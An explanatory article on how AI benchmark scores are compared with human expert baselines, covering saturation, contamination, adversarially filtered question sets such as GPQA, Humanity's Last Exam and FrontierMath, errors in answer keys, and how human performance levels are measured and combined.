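# How AI Benchmarks Are Judged Against Human Experts, and How Capability Milestones Are Set and Revised

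## Benchmarks, human baselines and milestones: the basic ideas

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with people. Each question or task is called an item. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a short program to write, or a photograph with a question about it. The score is usually the percentage of items answered correctly. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments use them to judge what the model can do.

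A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the items are. Researchers usually address this with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. A score of 80% on an unfamiliar test means more beside a trained chemist's score, because most readers have some idea of what a chemist can do. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers, users and policymakers all need such baselines to interpret AI results. Many milestones for AI progress are also based on human performance, such as beating a world champion or matching the typical expert, and forecasters try to predict when AI systems will reach them.

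### What three numbers license

Suppose a chemistry test has 100 questions. A model answers 80 correctly, a group of specialists averages 65, and a group of educated laypeople averages 35.

On these items, under these conditions, the model did better than the average specialist. Specialists scored 30 points higher than laypeople, which shows that training in chemistry helps a great deal and that the test draws on specialist knowledge. Few other conclusions are safe. One specialist could have scored 90 even though the average was 65, and the 20 items that the model missed could all be ones that nearly every specialist got right. The three scores also don't measure the parts of a chemist's work that the test omits, such as choosing which experiment to run.

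Guessing also raises scores. If every item has four options, a person who knows nothing will score about 25. On the simple assumption that every answer was either known or a blind guess, the laypeople got about 13 right without guessing, the specialists 53 and the model 73.

A score also depends on which items the test's author happened to pick. For a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which for the model is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The model could easily have scored 74 or 86 on another 100 items of the same kind, so a rival model's score of 84 doesn't show that the rival is better. If the two models' errors are independent, the gap would have to be about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

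An average also hides how consistent a model is. A model that averages 80% on 100 items might solve the same 80 every time, or solve each item four times out of five. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, arranged in families of four near-identical versions. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%. Their scores fell to 92.4% and 63.0% under a stricter rule, which gives credit for a family only if the model gets each of the four versions right on all four tries. Four people each attempted one version of every task once and got 90.8% of their answers right, so there is no human score under the stricter rule.

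The conditions under which people take a test can change the human baseline by more than the gap between humans and AI. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images to volunteers. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and read the question only afterwards, averaged 66.9%. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked averaged 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored above the first average and 6 above the second, so either result could be reported as "AI outperforms humans".

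Published benchmarks often leave out the details readers need to choose between such headlines. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced visual tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline, while only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are too loose and too poorly documented to support the common claim of "super-human" performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already made this criticism of language-understanding tests, and added that the evidence did not show people to be better either. In chemistry and biology, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers to give the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, or to explain why they made no human comparison.

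### Four meanings of "hard"

People who call a task hard for AI, or marvel that AI has done a hard thing, may mean any of four things.

People who call a task hard may mean that few people can do it, which depends on who is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two members of the public, out of a panel of about ten, beat each game. All ten players beat one of the games, but only 2 of 14 beat another.

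People may call a task difficult because it takes an expert a long time. Checking every cross-reference in a thousand-page contract takes days, but any careful lawyer can do it. Researchers use this sense of difficulty when they estimate an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

A benchmark may also be called hard because AI models fail at it, which does not imply that people find it hard. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built 85 items that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. This kind of difficulty does not last long. GPT-5.5 also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but a later model from the same developer, GPT-6 Astra, has since nearly completed that benchmark.

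Finally, they may mean that nobody has done it yet, as with an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Such a task has no human baseline or answer key. It may remain unsolved because generations of experts have failed at it or because few have ever tried.

In practice, these meanings don't always match. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models from several developers give the wrong answer to one of their test items, which is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

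### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. A model can reach the human baseline before this happens. In the invented chemistry test, the model has outscored the specialists, but 20 items remain on which a better model could do better.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, call the result *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²). When calculating the standard error, they replace the number of test items with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating. On a 100-item test, the index is 0.95 if the top five models score between 95 and 97, and 0.11 if they range from 50 to 80. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index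 of 0.7 or more, which they count as high. The index would also be high for five models bunched at 20%, which they call stagnation and admit is hard to tell apart from saturation in practice.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to score higher on the index. Keeping the items private made no visible difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to support a firm conclusion.

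Developers tend to stop reporting a test once it saturates. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which several models had already scored above 90%. It warns that developers may also drop a test because of its cost or for the sake of their image.

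If a test measures a skill well, saturation (near-perfect scores from many models) means that the models have the skill. But saturation can also result from a lenient scoring rule. On Humanity's First Exam, the twelve best models all score above 99% if one success in sixteen tries at a family is enough, but their scores range from 63% to 92% if every try must succeed.

### Contamination

A high score may also reflect memory, because a model's training data can contain test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the web, where many published tests also appear. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple check, using a problem from GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions. If a model receives only the words "Jerica is" and continues "twice Louis' age", exactly as the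 problem does, it has very probably memorised the problem.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a larger version of this check, on four publicly available models and 20 benchmarks. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test item, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next test items in order, including a spelling mistake in one of the official solutions. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, together with their reference solutions. When the experimenters gave it no credit for items it had reproduced, its average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

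That correction can be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them before. It also misses leaked items that aren't word-for-word copies. Suppose that 30 of the 100 items on the invented chemistry test had leaked and the model got all 30 right. Giving it no credit for them would leave it with 50 out of 100. It would be fairer to score the model only on the 70 clean items, where it got 50 right, or 71%, and compare that with the specialists' average on the same 70.

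### Chess and Go

Researchers once compared board-game programs with people without these methods, by having them play each other. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess computer, the machine lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, under standard tournament time controls. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol by 4–1. Hassabis (2016) announced the terms in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* before the first game: Chinese rules, no handicap, and two hours for each player plus three 60-second overtime periods.

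These matches were convincing because the game supplied the scoring rule, tournament play had already identified the strongest people, and human and machine faced the same task at the same time. Even so, a match settles only a narrow question. Deep Blue's 1997 win showed that a machine could beat the champion in a match, though Kasparov suspected that a human had helped it. It did not show that machines were reliably the stronger players. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between top players and programs on ordinary computers ended in draws, and such programs did not win decisively until 2005 and 2006.

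Most work, such as diagnosing rashes or drafting contracts, has no world champion for a machine to beat, and two experts who mark the same contract may well disagree. The International Mathematical Olympiad comes closer than most tests to a direct match because it has a common paper and official marks. For other tests, someone has to decide which human the machine must beat. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize at first measured efficiency against the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median (middle-ranked) player after noticing that a single lucky run could set the standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. The share would presumably have been smaller against the second-best player.

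### Milestones and forecasts

A capability milestone is a stated achievement by an AI system that people agree to watch for, bet on or act upon. An example is "beats the world champion in a match under tournament rules". "Understands chemistry" is too vague, because two observers could disagree about whether the same model had achieved it. Milestones with numbers can also be vague. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The outcome of a bet on "95% on ARC-AGI-3" would have depended on which setup counted, which the bettors might never have discussed. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as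 efficiently as a human can.

Forecasters usually forecast a milestone by giving a probability by a date ("30% by the end of 2028") or a median date. One person's median is the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of happening. Someone whose median is 2030 therefore thinks there is an even chance that it will happen later, and isn't predicting that it will happen in 2030. A group's median is the middle answer when the members' answers are put in order. If five people answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2060, the group's median is 2030, but their average is 2036 because the 2060 answer makes it later.

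A single event can rarely prove a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been a good one. Testing the forecaster takes a long record, in which about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance should have occurred. Claims that a milestone arrived early therefore need careful reading. In DeepMind's account of the Go match, Hassabis, who ran the company that built the winning program, calls the victory a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted", but he does not name the forecasters or give their odds. A Go expert who in 2014 had put the median date for a computer win at 2026, with a one-in-five chance of a win by 2016, would have been surprised by the result without having made a bad forecast.

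## How questions are selected to be hard

The rule for selecting a hard test's questions determines which kind of difficulty the test measures. GPQA, a science test from 2023, kept questions that specialists could answer but clever people outside the field could not. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that the AI models of the time got wrong. For FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote new problems and rated them by how much work a solution should take.

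### GPQA: questions for specialists

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) published *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, wrote the questions. Another specialist in the field tried to answer each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a further specialist tried the new version. Then three people with similar training in a different subject attempted it, searching the web as much as they liked. The paper describes the questions as "Google-proof" because of this last step.

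Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered their questions correctly and when outsiders failed. Ambiguous questions paid badly because specialists got them wrong too.

Specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, while outsiders with a search engine answered 34% correctly after spending an average of more than half an hour on each. Blind guessing yields 25%, so the time and the search engine helped the outsiders very little. The specialists' score looks low for questions in their own field. Rein and colleagues put it at 74% after excluding clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards, and faulty questions may account for some of the remaining gap.

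Developers mostly quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. Because Diamond includes only questions those specialists got right, a fair human baseline has to come from new specialists.

In 2023, Rein and colleagues' best GPT-4 system scored 39% on the main set, slightly above the outsiders. Google reported 94.3% on Diamond for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The method ensured that the questions were hard for people outside the field, but this was little obstacle to a model trained on the literature of every field.

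### Humanity's Last Exam: questions that models failed

By early 2025 the best models had saturated MMLU, the general-knowledge test. In response, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created a much harder exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Humanity's Last Exam* as the last broad academic test of its kind that anyone should need. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

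Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without an image on two other OpenAI models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models could not answer, which produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve them, and the organisers and a group of trained reviewers picked the 2,500 that make up the public exam. The organisers and reviewers also kept a private set to catch models that do well only on the published questions. About three quarters of the public questions require a short exact answer, which another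 AI model checks against the answer key. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The first scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had not been on the panel, got 13.4% of the text-only questions right. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25.4% for Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025. In February 2026, Google reported 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without search or other tools, and developers have released several stronger models since.

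### What adversarial filtering does to a score

Adversarial filtering keeps only the candidate questions that chosen models answered wrongly. This reliably produces low scores, but they make the questions look somewhat harder than they are.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt. A test builder runs the model once and keeps only the questions it got wrong, about 500. Based on that run, the model scores 0% on the new test, but if the builder runs it again, it will get about half of the questions right. The model hasn't improved, and the new test is no harder than the old one, because the filter selected questions the model happened to miss. A stricter filter wouldn't help. If the builder kept only the questions the model missed five times in a row, about 31 would remain, and the model would still get about half of them right on the sixth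 try.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which gives the filter something to work with. Suppose that the model solves 500 of the questions nine times in ten and the other 500 one time in ten. One run leaves about 50 of the easy questions and 450 of the hard ones. On the next run the model solves 45 of each, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%. The filter has made the test harder, since the model would average 50% on the full 1,000, but the initial zero is still misleading. In general, if the model solves question *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its expected score on the retest is about

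Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / Σ (1 − *pᵢ*).

This is zero only if the model is perfectly consistent, so that every *pᵢ* is either 0 or 1.

Phan and colleagues say this inconsistency is why models scored above zero on an exam built from questions they had failed. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A rise from 3% to 30% is stronger evidence, because luck in the original filtering can't explain continued improvement from one generation of models to the next.

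Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. In the example with equally hard questions, a second model of the same ability, whose mistakes fall on different questions, would score 50% on its first attempt at the filtered test. It would look far better than the first model, whose recorded score is zero. Retesting the first model removes this error, but a bias remains if that model consistently fails certain questions, because the filter will have kept them.

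*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a sentence contains a grammatical error, in 30 languages. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences, half of them with an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five mid-range models misjudged it, and the linguists were paid only for sentences that qualified. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence in case this rule had tempted anyone to submit doubtful ones, and about 17% of the candidates failed. From the rest, Burkert and colleagues chose 100 sentences per language, favouring those that the most models had misjudged.

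Burkert and colleagues scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement, 0 for random guessing and −1 for being wrong every time. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often on a balanced set, the coefficient is twice its accuracy minus one, so 0.36 corresponds to 68% correct. They then tested five models on 541 sentences that had passed the linguists' review but were left out of the benchmark.

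| Model | Sentences left out | Filtered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

GPT-5.4 did worse than chance on the filtered sentences and fairly well on the sentences that were left out. Scores on the left-out sentences somewhat overstate the models' ability, because at most one of the five panel models had gotten each of those sentences wrong. A random sample of everything the linguists wrote would have given scores in between.

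Chance explains little of this gap, because Burkert and colleagues ran the panel at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, and they kept the strongest models off it. Most of the chosen sentences really are harder. The low scores therefore reflect the hardest parts of each language's grammar, and it would be wrong to conclude from Gemini's 0.36 that it can barely tell good Finnish from bad.

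The choice of panel affected the ranking. When Burkert and colleagues rescored the models on sentences that would have qualified even without a given company's panel model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to everyone else's, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed. xAI's newer Grok models had never been on the panel, so the company's gain suggests that they share the weaknesses of the older Grok model that was.

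Questions selected because models get them wrong don't have to be hard for people. For example, Kelly and colleagues started from models' mistakes when they put together the easy tasks of Humanity's First Exam.

### Wrong answers in the key

A worse side effect of adversarial filtering is that it can raise the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly gets no credit, so the question passes the filter as a hard one. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong official answer and that all of them passed. They would have made up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%, because the filter would have discarded most of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones.

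The reviewers had only a limited chance of catching such questions, because Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers relied instead on further checks, starting with an expert audit of 200 sampled questions in which the question writers could reply to any objection. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar faults, such as open-ended wording or answers that depended on rounding. Experts audited a fresh sample of 200 and disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. After the release, the organisers also offered a bounty for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

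In July 2025 Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, published a much higher estimate of the error rate, judging that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded with another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. They also showed that the figure for the same questions rises to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question.

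Phan and colleagues make a good case for using several reviewers. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed and that confirmed an answer. They also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some answers rest on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. The last point is less reassuring, because although such an answer may well be right, experts who can't confirm it can't tell a model's mistake from the contributor's. Phan and colleagues have promised a regularly updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions.

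Wrong answers in the key limit the score a model can reach. Suppose a share *e* of the key is wrong, the errors fall evenly across easy and hard questions, and a model never matches a wrong answer by chance. A model that answers a share *a* of the questions correctly will then score *a*(1 − *e*), and a perfect model will score 1 − *e*. If the 15.4% of answers disputed in the audit were all wrong, the ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam would be about 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 44.4% would mean that it was solving 52% of the questions with correct keys. Scores well above 85% would suggest that the experts had disputed too many answers or that the model had learned the key. *ReThinker* puts the average accuracy of human experts on the exam above 90%, which is hard to believe given this ceiling.

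### FrontierMath: new problems graded by effort

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write unpublished problems for *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The mathematicians included professors, writers of olympiad problems and winners of the Fields Medal. Each problem needed an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix, and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said the ones he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve".

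A specialist would typically need hours, and sometimes days, to solve one of these problems. Those times are largely estimates by authors and reviewers, although Epoch AI later tested a sample of the problems on teams of people in a contest. None of the six models tested at the launch in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they could write and run code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original collection had 300 problems in the lower three tiers and 50 in Tier 4.

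Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025, after Glazer found that OpenAI's o4-mini could already solve about 20% of the existing problems. According to Scientific American, mathematicians earned $7,500 for each new problem that o4-mini could not solve. Several dozen of them met at a two-day symposium to finish the set, and Epoch AI asked each to bring a problem that tested a method from their own research. The mathematicians therefore aimed for problems that required research-level effort, but they also had a strong financial reason to look for ones that o4-mini would fail. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini still scored highest among the models tested in July 2025, with 6.3%.

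OpenAI paid for much of this work. It owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see most of the solutions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* offers some evidence against this. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, but a model that had memorised the solutions would have done better on the 28.

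### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

People often summarise FrontierMath's history as a rise in scores from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a review of a forecasting survey, Epoch AI gives the best score as 2.0% when the survey opened, 24% after OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The survey opened before Tier 4 existed, so these figures cover the problems now in Tiers 1 to 3. The 94% comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which puts it in the same series as the 40%, so it presumably covers the same tiers.

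In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4. In all, 42% of the problems were corrected or removed, and 338 remain.

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 1 in 20, after reviewing a random sample a second time. The actual rate was eight times as high. A problem that takes one specialist a day to solve may take another nearly as long to check, and few reviewers can spend a day on each problem. The mistakes were found only once models had become good enough at mathematics to help look for them.

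Some of the rise from 40% to 94% must come from the corrections. The best model of 2025 scored 40.7% on 300 problems, which is 122 solved. If all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were impossible to get right, it solved 122 of 172 sound problems, or 71%. If only a third of the 300 had errors that mattered, it solved 122 of 200, or 61%. On either assumption, roughly half of the 53-point rise was progress and the rest came from the corrections. Going from 61% or 71% to 94% in nine months is still very fast.

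Tier 4 scores support the same conclusion. The reference site AgentWiki's *FrontierMath Benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 Pro 40% on the old version of Tier 4, or about 19 of the 48 private problems. A model that solved those 19 and all 12 corrected problems would have solved 31 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 76%. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections changed the models' scores much more than their rankings, which Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes as broadly similar before and after.

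The new scores may be slightly too high, because a reviewer who uses AI to look for errors will mostly find those where a model disagrees with the answer key, and will tend to miss any mistake that the model and the question's author share.

The Decoder also reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so the standard error of its score is about 5 points, and there could be a modest difference between the two. But mathematicians had expected Tier 4 to be far harder, and it was for earlier models such as GPT-5 Pro, which scored 13% on it in a single run. The effort a problem demands of a human expert had almost stopped predicting whether Fable 5 would solve it. Epoch AI now maintains a separate collection of problems that, according to *About FrontierMath*, have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians.

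## How the performance of human experts is measured

A human baseline is a small experiment in which researchers must recruit people, decide how much time and which tools to allow them, and reduce their answers to a single number. Wei and colleagues built a framework for making these choices, drawing on research into AI testing and on measurement theory, which deals with how to turn something like ability into a meaningful number. They condensed their recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines into a checklist, which they used to review published baselines.

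### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

The people whose results make up a "human" score can differ widely. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office work, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average. Each had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The professionals are the right group for testing whether AI could do their job, while the representative sample is better for testing whether it has the abilities most adults have. Contestants at the mathematical olympiad are different again, because their countries have already selected them for their skill at olympiad problems.

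Pay and time affect how hard people try. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and paid them £15 an hour. They answered 18 questions in an average of 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question. The outsiders who attempted GPQA spent more than half an hour on each question. Three minutes may be enough to check a simple fact, but a low score on a hard question after three minutes is weak evidence of what the person could have done.

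Human scores also depend on the equipment people use. V\* is a test of small details in large images, with a published human score of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested volunteers on 96 of its items, accuracy was only 60.6%, even when people knew the question in advance and looked for as long as they liked. With two answers to choose from, guessing alone would have given 50%. The volunteers saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see. On one item, 13 of 14 models of the most common type were right, but at most two of five people were. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

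They also found that human accuracy on 192 items fell by 16 to 21 points when they replaced the two-option format with the benchmarks' original lists of up to five options.

Readers often can't tell how a benchmark's builders measured human performance. In Kang and colleagues' audit of visual tests, 28% of the reports gave a human score without stating how many people produced it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources people had during the test and any differences between the human and AI tests. It also asks them to justify the human statistic they chose if it is neither the mean nor the one they report for the model.

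### Four human levels from one set of answers

The choice of statistic matters. In the invented chemistry test of 100 questions, the model scored 80 and the specialists averaged 65. Suppose there were ten specialists, who scored 50, 54, 58, 61, 64, 66, 68, 71, 75 and 83. All ten got 30 of the questions right. On each of another 44 questions, seven specialists were right, and on each of another 21, only two were. Nobody solved the last five.

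| How the ten results are combined | Human level | The model's 80 is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65 | above it |
| Majority vote on each question | 74 | above it |
| Best individual | 83 | below it |
| Anyone solved it | 95 | below it |

A developer could truthfully say that the model beats a panel of ten specialists even if one of them outperforms it.

A majority vote raises the score on questions that most experts get right and lowers it on questions that only a few get right. Here it gains 13.2 points over the mean by getting full marks on the 44 questions that 70% of the specialists answered correctly. It loses 4.2 points on the 21 hard questions, where the two people who know the answer are outvoted, so it still scores higher than the mean overall.

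The best individual's score is partly luck. If ten specialists each had the same 65% chance of answering any question correctly, the top score would still average about 72%, and it would be higher with more specialists.

The pooled score, which counts a question as solved if anyone solved it, grows even faster with the size of the group. If each person independently solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 21 hard questions, *p* is about 0.2, so one specialist would solve about 20% of them, ten together would solve about 89%, and thirty would solve nearly all. A pooled score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of people, and a fair comparison would give the model as many attempts as there were people.

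Which level to use depends on what the comparison is for. The mean is the best guide for someone who would otherwise hire a specialist more or less at random. The best individual's score is relevant only if the employer can identify that person in advance. The pooled score shows that a question is solvable, but ten chemists with ten different answers are of little use unless someone can check which answer is right. Pooling is more reasonable in mathematics, where such checking is sometimes possible.

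### Teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath

On 30 March 2025 (the date given in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*), about forty people gathered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes them as exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five for 4.5 hours on 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

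The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, or between four and five problems, with most scoring between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22% (five problems). Together, the teams solved 35% (eight problems), including all five that the model solved. The model's lead over the average team was less than one problem, which Epoch AI rightly treats as a tie.

Epoch AI favoured the human teams by choosing problems that either needed little background or suited the participants' fields. It wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, where it thought AI was already far ahead. But the teams were also at a disadvantage because none had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects, and they had little time. If the members divided the problems among themselves, 4.5 hours allowed roughly 50 minutes of one person's time per problem, while FrontierMath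 problems typically take a specialist hours.

The contest also had a larger share of the hardest problems than the full benchmark (70% versus 40%). Epoch AI therefore reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini an estimated score of 37% on the full benchmark, and its actual score was 19%. The easier contest problems were probably easier than others in their tiers. Epoch AI's preferred human level of 30–50% relies on this adjustment, so it is likely too high as an estimate of how these teams would have scored on the full benchmark under the same time limit.

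Some teams may also have received no credit for correct answers because of errors in the answer key. Epoch AI later found faults in FrontierMath, and if the contest problems were typical, around ten of the 23 had one. Errors in the key would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison with o4-mini, since the teams and the model were graded with the same key.

### Scores on a scale set by an expert

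Many research tasks have no right answer, only better and worse results. A benchmark builder can still make different tasks comparable by fixing two points on a scale. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) uses problems from machine-learning competitions, and sets 0 at the organisers' starting solution and 100 at the best human entry:

score = 100 × (agent − starting solution) / (best human − starting solution)

If the starting solution is 60% accurate, the best human entry 80% and the AI agent's 65%, the agent scores 25 because it made 25% of the best human's improvement. If the best human entry were 90% accurate, the same agent would score 17. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from 2024, similarly sets 1.0 at an expert reference score. A model can score higher than that, such as 1.3, and 1.0 does not represent the average expert.

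*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this kind of scale to compare AI models with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each had research experience that matched the task. They were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run the code for both the experts and the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

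At least two experts, and on average three, attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human level. Each model's score was the average of six runs. This favours people, because it compares the best human attempt with a model's average. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5's final results averaged 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn's headline figure, "2.3 times as efficient", describes the same runs as "14% better" but is larger because it measures speed. They take the lower of the two final scores and compare how long the model and the expert took to reach it, counting the full 40 hours for the lower scorer. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. For Opus 5.5 the multiplier was 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. They measured the newest models against an earlier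 one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result.

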